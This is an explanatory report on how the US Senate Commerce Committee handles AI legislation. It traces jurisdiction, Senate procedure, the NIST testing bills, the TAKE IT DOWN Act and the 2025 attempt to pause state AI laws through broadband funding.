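# The US Senate Commerce Committee and federal AI legislation

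## What the committee controls and how an AI bill moves through it

The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation is a permanent committee that handles subjects ranging from fisheries to spaceflight. Most of the Senate's bills on artificial intelligence pass through it because it oversees the federal bodies that set technical standards, fund research and police consumer markets. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, has chaired it since January 2025. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, chaired it for the previous four years and is now the ranking member, the minority party's senior senator on the committee. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that the party takes control, and gains the power to subpoena, on 3 January 2027. Cantwell may then return to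 the chair.

Congress has passed no general law regulating AI, so the committee's record consists of narrower laws and many more bills that failed. The stage at which those bills failed depended a good deal on Senate procedure.

### Jurisdiction

Rule XXV of the Senate's standing rules divides subjects among committees, and AI is not among them. The Commerce Committee bases its claim to AI on older subjects, including communications and interstate commerce, according to *U.S. Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation*, an archived page from its website. Rule XXV also gives the committee jurisdiction over the regulation of consumer products and services, standards and measurement, and science and technology policy. The committee also oversees the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Science Foundation and the White House Office of Science and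 Technology Policy (OSTP), according to *Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee*, a guide from the American Institute of Physics.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, develops measurements and technical standards. In January 2023 it published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, which tests models under agreements with their developers. The National Science Foundation pays for university research, including a network of AI institutes, and runs a pilot program that gives academics access to computing power. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president and coordinates research policy across agencies.

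The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), also in the Commerce Department, advises the president on internet policy. In 2024 it studied whether the government should restrict AI models whose weights anyone can download, and recommended monitoring them instead. It matters to AI legislation mostly because it runs the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which has about $42 billion for building internet networks, and Congress can attach conditions to the grants.

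The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) differs in that it can take companies to court. Its basic statute bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices and does not mention AI, but the commission has applied it to AI products. In December 2023, for instance, it reached a settlement that barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. The extent of this power is disputed. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz* records that Cruz, as ranking member in 2023, wrote to the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, to ask about her plans to regulate AI without explicit authority from Congress.

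Of these five bodies, only the FTC has general enforcement power over companies. A senator who wants a binding rule for AI developers therefore has to have the FTC enforce it or give another agency a power it has never had, but can get voluntary standards by giving NIST another task.

The Commerce Department also has strong influence over the AI industry through export controls, but Rule XXV of the U.S. Senate's *Standing Rules of the Senate* gives that subject to the Banking Committee. On 3 December 2026, Cantwell therefore had to ask the Banking chair, Tim Scott, and Cruz to convene a joint hearing on 17 December so that she could question Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about Nvidia and advanced AI chips reaching China. In her letter, included in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Requests Senate Banking & Commerce Committees Jointly Convene Public Hearing* (2026), she argued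 that Commerce members have "longstanding interests and equities" in the matter.

Other committees' jurisdictions also overlap awkwardly with Commerce's. The Judiciary Committee handles antitrust, copyright and most questions of who can sue whom. The Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee covers the workplace and shares jurisdiction over the National Science Foundation. Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs covers the government's own use of AI, and Armed Services covers the military's. The Appropriations Committee decides each year how much money the agencies get, regardless of what Commerce has authorized. Senators sometimes deal with the overlap by writing letters together. For example, Cantwell and Mike Rounds, a Republican who chairs the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote to the White House urging a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber threats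 (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*).

### From referral to the floor

When a senator introduces a bill, the presiding officer refers it to the committee that handles its main subject, on the advice of the parliamentarian, the Senate's nonpartisan rules expert. The way senators draft a bill therefore affects which committee receives it. A bill requiring NIST to write testing standards goes to Commerce, while one letting people sue AI developers for defective products usually goes to Judiciary.

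The chair then decides whether the bill gets a hearing and whether it gets a markup, the meeting at which a committee amends a bill and votes on sending it to the full Senate. Most bills get neither. The 2015–2016 *Rules of the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation* set regular meetings for the first and third Wednesdays of the month and let the chair call others as he thought necessary. Under the Senate's rules, three members can request a special meeting, and if the chair refuses, a majority of the committee can call one. But the chair's party holds the majority, so some of its members would have to defy the chair, who can normally block a bill by taking no action on it.

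If a majority of members attend and vote for the bill, the committee reports it and it goes on the Senate's calendar. The majority leader decides which bills on the calendar the Senate takes up, and a great many are never taken up. The Senate can pass a bill quickly by unanimous consent, without a recorded vote. The leader's staff ask every office whether anyone objects, and any senator can stop the bill by objecting.

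The AV START Act shows how refusing unanimous consent can stall a bill with wide support. John Thune, a South Dakota Republican who then chaired the committee, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the bill on self-driving cars in 2017. Existing law let a manufacturer sell 2,500 vehicles a year that did not meet federal safety standards written with human drivers in mind. The bill would have raised that limit in steps to 80,000. It would also have preempted (overridden) state rules on how the cars are designed and built, and required manufacturers to submit safety reports. The committee approved it by voice vote that October, but several Democrats, including Dianne Feinstein of California, then refused consent on safety grounds. Thune spent much of 2018 looking for a larger bill to attach it to but did not find one, and the bill expired with that Congress.

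A leader facing an objection can still move a bill forward, but ending debate takes the votes of 60 of the 100 senators. This often has to be done twice, once on whether to take up the bill and again on the bill itself, and each round takes days. Few AI bills have seemed worth a week of the Senate's time, so the successful ones have tended to pass as part of a larger bill, typically the annual defense authorization.

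The 2026 election does not remove this obstacle. John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote in a letter of 19 November that Democrats "could hold as many as 56 seats" (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Even with 56, they would need four Republicans to end debate on an AI bill. The bill would then need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

### The narrower way round

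Budget reconciliation lets a budget bill pass the Senate by simple majority. Congress first adopts a budget resolution that instructs particular committees to change spending, revenue or the debt limit by given amounts. The committees write their portions, and the Senate debates the combined bill for at most 20 hours before voting, so it doesn't need 60 votes to end debate.

The Byrd Rule limits what a reconciliation bill can contain. Any senator can challenge a provision that changes neither spending nor revenue, or whose effect on them is "merely incidental" to some other policy. The presiding officer rules on the challenge, with advice from the parliamentarian. If the challenge succeeds, the provision is removed and the rest of the bill proceeds. Keeping the provision takes 60 votes, the threshold that reconciliation is meant to avoid.

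An ordinary regulation of AI companies would struggle in reconciliation. A requirement to test a model before release might cost the government something to administer, but that cost would clearly be incidental to its purpose. Regulatory policy can get through if it is made a condition of federal money, and Cruz tried this in 2025 with the moratorium, a proposal to stop states enforcing their AI laws for a period of years. The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025) described a version in which states could draw on a $500 million AI infrastructure fund only if they gave up regulating AI for a decade. The Senate removed an amended version by 99 votes to 1, as Roll Call reported, so the moratorium lacked even the smaller number of votes that reconciliation requires.

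### Nominations

The committee also examines the president's nominees for the Commerce Department, OSTP and the FTC. The Senate confirms them by simple majority, so they do not need 60 votes. Senators use the hearings to get nominees' positions on the record while the nominees still need their votes.

Lutnick appeared before the committee on 29 January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek had alarmed American investors with a cheap and capable model. He said DeepSeek had found ways around US chip restrictions, and promised to be tough about it. He also recommended NIST's cybersecurity standards as a template for AI, with a light touch from government. The Senate confirmed him by 51 votes to 45. Michael Kratsios, the nominee to lead OSTP, had his hearing on 25 February and was confirmed more easily, by 74 to 25.

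Such promises are hard to enforce. In her December 2026 letter, Cantwell accused Lutnick's department of weakening safeguards against chip diversion, close to the opposite of what he had told the committee. Once an official is in office, the committee's remaining tools are hearings and subpoenas, which a ranking member can only request.

### The record before 2023

Four senators have chaired the committee since 2015: Thune, Roger Wicker of Mississippi from 2019, Cantwell from 2021 and Cruz from 2025. Cruz had already held a hearing on AI, titled "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence", on 30 November 2016, when he headed the subcommittee on space, science and competitiveness. The witnesses included Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, then a nonprofit about a year old. The hearing did not lead directly to a bill.

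The committee's hearings from 2019 to 2021 were more hostile. They concerned "persuasive technology", the use of algorithms to keep people on a website or app. Thune led one in June 2019, where the former Google design ethicist Tristan Harris testified. Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, led another in December 2021, two months after the whistleblower Frances Haugen testified about Facebook to a different Commerce subcommittee. Thune's proposed remedy, the Filter Bubble Transparency Act, would have required large platforms to offer a version of their feeds without personalized ranking.

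| Measure | What it does or would have done | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FUTURE of AI Act (2017) | Set up a federal advisory committee on AI | Died |
| AV START Act (2017) | Loosen limits on self-driving cars, preempt state design rules, require safety reports | Passed committee, died in 2018 |
| Algorithmic Accountability Act (2019, later reintroduced) | Make companies assess automated decision systems for bias and other harms, under FTC rules | No markup |
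| Filter Bubble Transparency Act (2019) | Make platforms offer feeds without personalized ranking | Died |
| IOGAN Act (2020) | Direct NIST and the National Science Foundation to support research on deepfakes | Law in December 2020, on its own |
| National AI Initiative Act (2020) | Coordinate federal AI research, create an advisory committee, order NIST's risk framework | Law in January 2021, inside the annual defense bill |
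| AI provisions of the CHIPS and Science Act (2022) | Authorize AI work at NIST and the National Science Foundation | Law in August 2022, inside a package led by semiconductor subsidies |

The measures that became law assign work to federal agencies, while the two that would only have put new duties on companies died. The advisory committee in the 2020 law closely resembles one that Cantwell and others had proposed three years earlier in the FUTURE of AI Act, which had failed. The 2020 law was part of a defense bill that Trump vetoed for reasons unrelated to AI, and Congress overrode the veto.

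Nearly all bills die, so a handful of failures is weak evidence that duties on companies caused them. The AV START Act also doesn't fit that explanation well, because it mainly relaxed rules and failed even though the car industry wanted it. Somebody stood to lose from both that bill and the Algorithmic Accountability Act. By contrast, few people oppose research money and coordinating offices, so a leader can attach them to a defense bill without trouble.

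A later law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, supports that reading. Cruz introduced it with the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It went through the Commerce Committee, passed the Senate by unanimous consent and became law in May 2025. It requires online platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a victim's request, and the FTC enforces it. This is a real duty on companies, but it targets a harm that hardly anyone in the Senate would defend.

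### Whether a standing committee is the right place

Senate leaders have doubted for some time that AI fits into the committee system. In 2023 the Democratic majority leader, Chuck Schumer of New York, organized nine "AI Insight Forums", at which executives, researchers and advocates briefed senators from all committees together. The public and press could not attend. Commerce's meetings are open unless members vote to close them, but that rule did not apply to the forums because they were not committee meetings.

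In May 2024, after most of a year's work, Schumer and three colleagues turned the results into a roadmap. They asked for at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research and left most of the legislation to the existing committees, which would otherwise have handled it from the start.

Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argue in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that secrecy was a consequential mistake. They complain that the roadmap had little on guardrails and mentioned data centers once, and that without public hearings neither the press nor voters understood why Congress needed to act. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations. The complaint about openness is fair, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why bills failed, because bills that went through Commerce in the ordinary way did no better. According to IAPP's *A view from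 DC*, Cantwell has said that seven of them cleared the committee and then "kind of got stuck in the lame duck", the session after the 2024 election. One was the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would write NIST's testing center into law.

The question of a select committee on AI returned with the 2026 election. In NBC exit polls that Hickok and Rotenberg cite, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but because the polls grouped the two, the result can't separate worry about AI from worry about electricity bills. Ruben Gallego of Arizona had already urged the creation of a bipartisan select committee in a letter his office announced in *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*. Luján had made the same call in September, as Keith (2026) reported in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee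 on AI*.

Hickenlooper took it up in his letter of 19 November to Schumer and to Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who was challenging Schumer for the leadership. He wanted a committee that would complement the existing ones and have "the power and resources" to keep pace with the technology. POPVOX's *Commerce, Science, and Transportation* shows that he is the ranking member of Commerce's subcommittee on consumer protection, technology and data privacy, so he would already have as good a claim as anyone to handle AI bills under the present arrangement.

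Van Hollen proposed a bipartisan joint committee, arguing that AI affects the work of every standing committee in the Senate. Giella (2026) reported in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* that, according to Schumer's spokesperson, Schumer had been working for months with the incoming committee chairs on an AI agenda for January.

A select committee could cover more ground, taking evidence on chips, jobs and model safety without needing the Banking Committee's permission. The resolution creating it would determine whether it could also send bills to the floor. The Senate's Select Committee on Intelligence has that power, but its Special Committee on Aging does not. Without it, an AI committee would pass its conclusions to Commerce and the other standing committees, much as the Insight Forums did. Granting it would take jurisdiction from the standing committees,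 whose chairs are among the people whose agreement a Senate leader needs. Bills would still face the 60-vote threshold in either case, as would the resolution creating the committee.

Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as leader on 1 December 2026, according to MPR News' *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). This probably favors the standing committees, at least at first, because he has worked with their incoming chairs. If Cantwell becomes a chair, she already has a proposal. In October she released an AI framework that includes a federal role in testing, covered in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

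## Bills to set AI standards and test models through NIST

As chair, Cantwell introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178) in April 2024 with Todd Young, an Indiana Republican. The bill would have made AI testing a permanent government service, voluntary for companies. Seven more senators cosponsored it, including Schumer and the Republicans Marsha Blackburn, Roger Wicker and Mike Rounds.

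Only three of the 51 hearings that the Senate Commerce Committee held in 2023 and 2024 had AI in their titles, according to its *Legislative Activities Report* (2025): one on transparency in September 2023, one on privacy in July 2024, and one on fraud and scams that November. Cantwell also used the July hearing to revive her privacy bill, and Axios (2024) reported that she wanted to mark it up alongside some AI bills at the end of the month. The committee marked up the AI bills but not the privacy bill.

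### What S. 4178 would have made permanent

The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute at NIST under President Biden's executive order of October 2023. S. 4178 would have established it in law. The version that the committee sent to the floor, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), gave NIST 90 days to establish an institute with that name. The institute would help companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices" for assessing AI systems.

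The institute could have assessed any AI system, but only with public information or information the developer volunteered. It would also have supported red-teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws), checked whether existing tests work, and written guidelines on detecting and labeling AI-generated content. The bill gave NIST no new enforcement power, so a developer that refused to share an unreleased model would have faced no penalty.

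Developers that cooperated could have decided which of their material was confidential, and that material would have been exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets the public request government records. NIST would have been allowed to publish only aggregated results with the names removed. This secrecy probably would have encouraged companies to take part, but the public might never have learned which model did badly.

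The committee also narrowed the institute's job between April and July. The original bill's list of functions included research on measuring model safety and methods for tracking incidents in which AI causes harm. The final list omits both, although its wording would have let NIST add to it.

Commerce and the Energy Department would have run more demanding tests in a separate seven-year program of testbeds, which are facilities for rigorous and repeatable testing. The program would have used the Energy Department's national laboratories, including classified facilities if necessary. The bill gave priority to security risks, such as a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks on its own or to contribute to chemical, biological or nuclear threats. Here too, developers could choose whether to submit their models. Commerce would normally have had to reimburse the laboratories, so the amount of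 testing would have depended on its budget.

Under other provisions, OSTP would have picked 20 datasets for federal investment, choosing ones that private companies were unlikely to pay for. Commerce would have sought coalitions with "like-minded" governments on AI standards, partly to get American standards adopted internationally. China could not have joined until the US Trade Representative found that it was keeping the commitments it made on entering the World Trade Organization.

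### What a law adds to an existing institute

A president can revoke an executive order at any time. MeriTalk noted in 2024 that the institute's future beyond that year was in doubt because the Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order. If a statute established the institute, a commerce secretary could still neglect it, but only Congress could abolish it or remove any of its listed functions.

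Parts of S. 4178 needed legislation regardless of who was president. An agency cannot create the kind of exemption from the Freedom of Information Act that the bill offered to developers. NIST also needed Congress to raise the number of technical experts it may hire on specially set pay from 15 to 30.

The section creating the institute set no budget for it, so even if the bill had become law, the Appropriations Committee could have given the institute too little money to do much.

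### The July 2024 markup

The committee pulled S. 4178 from a markup in May 2024, according to DLA Piper, and Axios (2024) reported that the next markup was postponed several times. By the time the committee met on 31 July, Cruz had filed dozens of amendments. One would have replaced the entire bill, frozen for ten years any federal AI regulations based on Biden's executive order or the White House's "AI Bill of Rights", and required Congress to approve the Commerce Department's major AI rules. It had no cosponsors and was not included in the bill. A year later, Cruz proposed a ten-year freeze on state AI regulations.

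The committee approved ten AI bills that day, according to Mintz's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024). The votes below come from the committee's posted record (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024).

| Bill | Working part | Committee vote |
|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178) | Write the AI Safety Institute into law and create testbeds | Voice vote |
| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (S. 3312) | Make companies that deploy the highest-impact AI assess its risks | Voice vote |
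| VET AI Act (S. 4769) | Have NIST write voluntary guidelines for checking AI systems, both by developers and by outside evaluators | Voice vote |
| CREATE AI Act (S. 2714) | Establish the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers shared computing power and data | 19 to 7 |
| NSF AI Education Act (S. 4394) | Support AI education and professional development through the National Science Foundation | Voice vote |
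| TEST AI Act (S. 3162) | Strengthen NIST's existing duty to set up AI testbeds | Voice vote, in a block |
| Promoting United States Leadership in Standards Act (S. 3849) | Have NIST and the State Department help Americans take part in writing technical standards | Voice vote, in a block |
| Small Business AI Training Act (S. 4487) | Have Commerce develop training materials for small firms | Voice vote, in a block |
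| AI Public Awareness and Education Campaign Act (S. 4596) | Have Commerce inform the public about AI's benefits and risks | Voice vote, in a block |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (S. 4569) | Make platforms remove intimate images published without consent | Voice vote, in a block |

Voice votes leave no record of who opposed a bill, so the vote on the CREATE AI Act is the only clear measure of division over AI that day. The committee had 14 members on the Democratic side, which means at least five Republicans voted for the act.

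S. 3312 stands out because it would have placed duties on companies in general business as well as on agencies. It would have required firms deploying "critical-impact" AI to conduct detailed risk assessments and told NIST to recommend safeguards for a wider class of "high-impact" systems, Transformer reported. It would also have set up a certification regime, according to IAPP. Thune, its lead sponsor, presented it as a way to protect consumers and "limit government intervention" (Office of Senator John Thune, *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee*, 2024). Four Republicans and four Democrats sponsored the bill, so Republicans were not uniformly against binding rules (U.S. Senate, *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024*, 2024). Thune has been majority leader since January 2025, but his bill has not become law.

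Two bills on labeling AI content do not appear in the committee's list of bills marked up in 2023 and 2024. The COPIED Act (S. 4674), which Cantwell introduced in July 2024 with Blackburn and Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, would have directed NIST to develop standards for provenance information, the data attached to a file that shows where it came from. It would also have required companies to let creators attach this information, and barred them from removing it or training AI on the marked work without consent. The AI Labeling Act, from Brian Schatz of Hawaii and John Kennedy of Louisiana, would have required a clear notice on AI-generated content.

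### The amendment that Cruz won

The committee adopted one of Cruz's more contentious amendments to S. 4178 by voice vote. It became section 304, which would have given OSTP a week to issue a directive barring federal agencies from promoting any of 13 ideas. The first nine concern race and sex, and include the idea that the United States is "fundamentally racist or sexist". The other four deal directly with AI. Agencies could not have recommended that developers design systems to prevent disparate impacts (worse average outcomes for a protected group), alter training data for that purpose, or assess such impacts before release. They also could not have called for official reviews of developers' data for bias or misinformation.

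The amendment's text restricts federal agencies and doesn't regulate what a model can write, although IT Brew (2024) described it as barring generative AI from promoting certain ideas. The outlet quoted Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a data scientist at Brown University, as saying the amendment would gut Biden's order and any future federal action on AI. He was right that it would have removed a good deal of existing policy, since checking for discrimination was central to the Biden administration's guidance on AI. But his claim about any future action goes too far, because the amendment would not have affected tests for cyberattack or weapons risks.

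Cantwell accepted the amendment anyway. A committee spokesperson said that she did so "knowing there will be many opportunities to fix the legislation", and that fighting it would have delayed the committee and given Cruz a platform. Accepting it got the bill out of committee the day before the August recess might have held it up, but left in a section that many of the bill's Democratic supporters would have wanted to remove.

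Transformer reported that other Cruz amendments also passed. Section 305 of the bill, which fits one of his complaints, would have required audits of the outside fellows and contractors who work on AI in federal agencies, including who pays them.

### Cruz's case against the package

Cruz's main charge was regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. He made the charge in remarks at the markup, which the committee published as *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*. In his account, wealthy AI entrepreneurs exaggerate the danger of their own products and place former employees in government. Those people write the rules, the companies applaud, and smaller rivals struggle with the cost of compliance. He called the existential dangers "all theoretical", warned that heavy regulation would drive innovation to China, and said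 AI laws should be "incremental and targeted".

OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft all endorsed S. 4178 that week. Support from such large companies fits Cruz's theory, but they might equally welcome free testing that carries no penalties. The bill's lack of enforcement power does not fully rebut his argument, because voluntary standards can still burden small firms if customers or courts come to expect them. His argument is stronger against S. 3312, which would have imposed compliance costs directly.

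The bill's sponsors also cited competition with China and other countries but drew the opposite conclusion. Young argued that partnerships between government and industry on voluntary standards would help America lead "while accounting for potential risks", according to MeriTalk.

After the November election, Cruz added an allegation of foreign influence. In a letter to Attorney General Merrick Garland on 21 November 2024, he wrote that European governments "have now moved to regulate within the United States, too" (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). His example was a San Francisco conference on AI safety testing led by Britain's AI Safety Institute. The committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) singled out the conference's co-host, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit that Cruz said had lobbied lawmakers and officials.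 FedScoop reported that he asked whether the centre had registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires certain foreign organizations engaged in political work to disclose information about that work.

The centre acknowledged the request. Cruz also cited an AI agreement between the United States and Britain and a treaty with several European governments, but the Biden administration had signed both openly. Business Day's *US senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence* (2024) noted that Britain had hosted the first global AI safety summit in 2023 and that the safety institutes founded since then shared expertise across borders. This looks more like ordinary diplomacy than covert influence. The narrower question of registration is whether the centre had to disclose its work, which could be lawful either way. Texas Republicans have remained suspicious of foreign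 influence. In July 2026 the Office of Congressman Lance Gooden announced a similar request to the Justice Department, this time about foreign adversaries.

### Why the NIST bills failed in 2024

The most obvious problem was a lack of time. In August 2024, Mintz judged that the bills were unlikely to pass in that Congress and expected Schumer to try attaching AI provisions to a must-pass bill at the end of the year. The Senate gave final approval to one candidate, the annual defense bill, on 18 December 2024, the same day Cantwell formally reported S. 4178 and S. 3312 to the full Senate. The Congress had about two weeks left by then.

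Cruz, who opposed the package and was about to become chair, could also have blocked unanimous consent alone. His party had just won an election on a platform that promised to repeal the order behind the institute. Republicans who liked the bill had little reason to pass it before their own president took office.

The House had a competing bill. The Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) compared the two and noted that the Senate version did not clearly identify the "Director" who would establish the institute, a problem that drafters could easily have fixed with more time.

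Only ten of the 60 bills that Commerce reported or discharged in 2023 and 2024 became law, three of them as part of other legislation. The AI bills' failure was therefore fairly normal, and Cruz does not account for all of it.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

One AI bill from the July markup, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, did become law. Cruz called it "a tailored solution to a real problem". The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in December 2024, but the House did not act in time. The Senate passed it again in February 2025, the House approved it by 409 votes to 2 in April, and Trump signed it on 19 May.

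The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, whether the images are real or computer-generated. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish such images is also a crime. For images of adults, prosecutors must show that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it, and the offense does not cover matters of public concern.

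Platforms have separate duties, which began on 19 May 2026. Besides meeting the 48-hour deadline, a platform that hosts users' content must provide a way to request removal and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The FTC can seek civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. Supporters pointed to Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager who spent months trying to get AI-generated nude images of herself removed from Snapchat.

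The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two digital rights groups, supported the aim but objected to the removal system. The act has no penalty for false requests, whereas copyright law lets people sue over knowingly false takedown notices. The act also protects platforms from liability when they remove lawful material in good faith. A platform with two days to decide will therefore find it safest to delete whatever someone complains about, including journalism or satire. The exception for matters of public concern does not prevent this, because it applies to the crime and not to the removal duty.

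Critics also worried about selective enforcement. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law for himself, and later that month he dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners. Wrongful removals will be hard to count because the act does not require platforms to publish figures on the requests they receive.

### The renamed institute and the 2026 bill

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, but the AI Safety Institute survived. Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025 (Axios, *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill*, 2026). He wanted it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, evaluate foreign models, and oppose foreign regulation of American companies.

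Lutnick could change the institute's name and purpose without asking Congress because no law fixed either. S. 4178 would have stopped him from changing the name. It would have limited him less in changing the purpose, because its list of functions was broad and already gave security a prominent place.

Young and Cantwell introduced a new version of their bill (S. 3952) on 26 February 2026, with Blackburn and Hickenlooper, and Young became the lead sponsor. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) uses Lutnick's name for the center but keeps most of the 2024 structure. As in the 2024 bill, testing is voluntary, developers decide what is confidential, NIST gets no new enforcement power, and the testbeds expire after seven years.

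The new bill gives the center about ten more functions. The center would help federal agencies run their own evaluations, examine safeguards against the use of AI in developing weapons, and study weak points in the chip supply chain. Some additions are further from its expertise, such as listing high-priority occupations for AI training. The Commerce and Energy departments would also have to organize a hackathon to look for security flaws. The bill drops Cruz's section 304 and a plan for a nonprofit foundation to support NIST, but keeps the audits of outside fellows.

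The longer list would be hard to carry out without more money. The section on the center still includes no budget, and the Software & Information Industry Association, which supports the bill, complained about NIST's lack of resources in a statement included in the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Future of AI Innovation* (2026).

The bill remained in committee in August 2026. Modern Action, a website that tracks legislation, listed its latest action as an order for a "star print", a corrected reprint. The bill will expire with this Congress on 3 January 2027 unless it passes first. Cantwell's October framework goes further than the bill. Roll Call reported that it would require continuous testing of frontier models, the most capable of their time, rather than leave testing voluntary for developers.

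## The 2025 attempt to stop states enforcing AI laws

While the NIST bills stalled in Congress, states passed their own AI laws. Colorado required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Utah made some businesses disclose when a customer was dealing with generative AI, and Tennessee's ELVIS Act gave people rights over computer imitations of their voices. Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* listed all three among the laws at risk in 2025, when Republicans in Congress tried to stop states enforcing such laws for ten years.

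### The House text

The moratorium began in the House, which passed it on 22 May 2025 as part of Trump's tax and budget bill. The vote was 215 to 214, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The bill, the US House of Representatives' *H.R. 1*, would have barred state and local governments from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce, though states could still have passed such laws.

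The term "automated decision system" extended the ban well beyond what most people call AI. It covered any process based on statistical modeling or data analytics that gives a score or recommendation meant to influence or replace a human decision. A formula for setting insurance premiums could fit that definition.

The House drafters probably meant to exempt both laws that mainly help companies deploy AI and general laws that treat AI like comparable products, provided that any fees were reasonable. But they joined these conditions with "and", so read literally, the text exempted only laws that met all of them. An ordinary fraud statute would not have qualified, because its main purpose is not to help companies deploy AI. A later Senate version used "or".

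A separate exception covered any provision that carries a criminal penalty. A state could therefore have prosecuted someone for distributing a sexual deepfake, but on Cantwell's reading it could not have let the victim sue.

### From a ban to a condition on broadband money

The House provision also gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize its computer systems, but the ban had no real connection to that spending. This exposed the ban to the Byrd Rule, which keeps provisions without a real budgetary effect out of a reconciliation bill. Arnold and Bullock (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, explain in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* that the ban had to be a "necessary term or condition" of federal spending.

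Cruz therefore moved the moratorium into the law governing BEAD, the $42 billion broadband program. His text of 5 June appears in the Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025). It added $500 million to the program, let states spend BEAD money on AI infrastructure, and denied BEAD money to states that enforced their AI laws. One clause still barred every eligible state from enforcing those laws, even if it took no money, so the text kept the House's ban and added a financial penalty.

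The parliamentarian cleared a revised version on the weekend of 21 June. It renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause" and set aside $25 million for negotiating bulk-purchase contracts for AI infrastructure. Axios (2025) reported that this money helped the provision pass her review, because parts of the section now had a small measurable effect on the budget.

The Senate parliamentarian soon reopened the review because it was unclear which funding the condition applied to. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who opposed the pause, called this "unusual but wonderful" (Axios, *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review*). On 27 June she approved the pause, provided it applied only to the new $500 million, according to a Democratic announcement (Axios, *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause*). Cruz declared the issue "settled" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Conservatives,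 Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*).

### How much money a state could lose

The dispute over money centered on the wording Cruz published on 25 June. His office said that the pause was voluntary and applied only to the new $500 million, and that the Congressional Budget Office had confirmed this (Broadband Breakfast, *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding*, 2025). Cantwell replied that the text "continues to hold $42 billion in BEAD funding hostage" (Senate Commerce Committee, *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old*).

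The wording gave her some grounds. One clause withheld "amounts made available to carry out this section" from states that did not comply, and "this section" meant the whole BEAD statute. Another let the Commerce Department take back "grant funds awarded" to such a state, without specifying which funds. NTIA, the Commerce agency that runs BEAD, had already committed the original money to the states, but Tech Policy Press' *Senate May Force States to Choose Between AI Oversight and Universal Broadband* pointed out that the states could not use most of it without further approvals.

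Suppose a state had a BEAD grant of $425 million and a law requiring chatbots to identify themselves. If NTIA divided the new fund in the same proportions as the original BEAD money, the state's share would be about $5 million. On Cruz's reading, the state could turn down the $5 million, keep its grant and continue enforcing its law.

On Cantwell's reading, even if the state had turned down the $5 million, it could not have paid any of its $425 million to the companies building its networks until it certified that it had stopped enforcing the law. She made this argument in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, using Utah, which had a $317 million grant, as her example.

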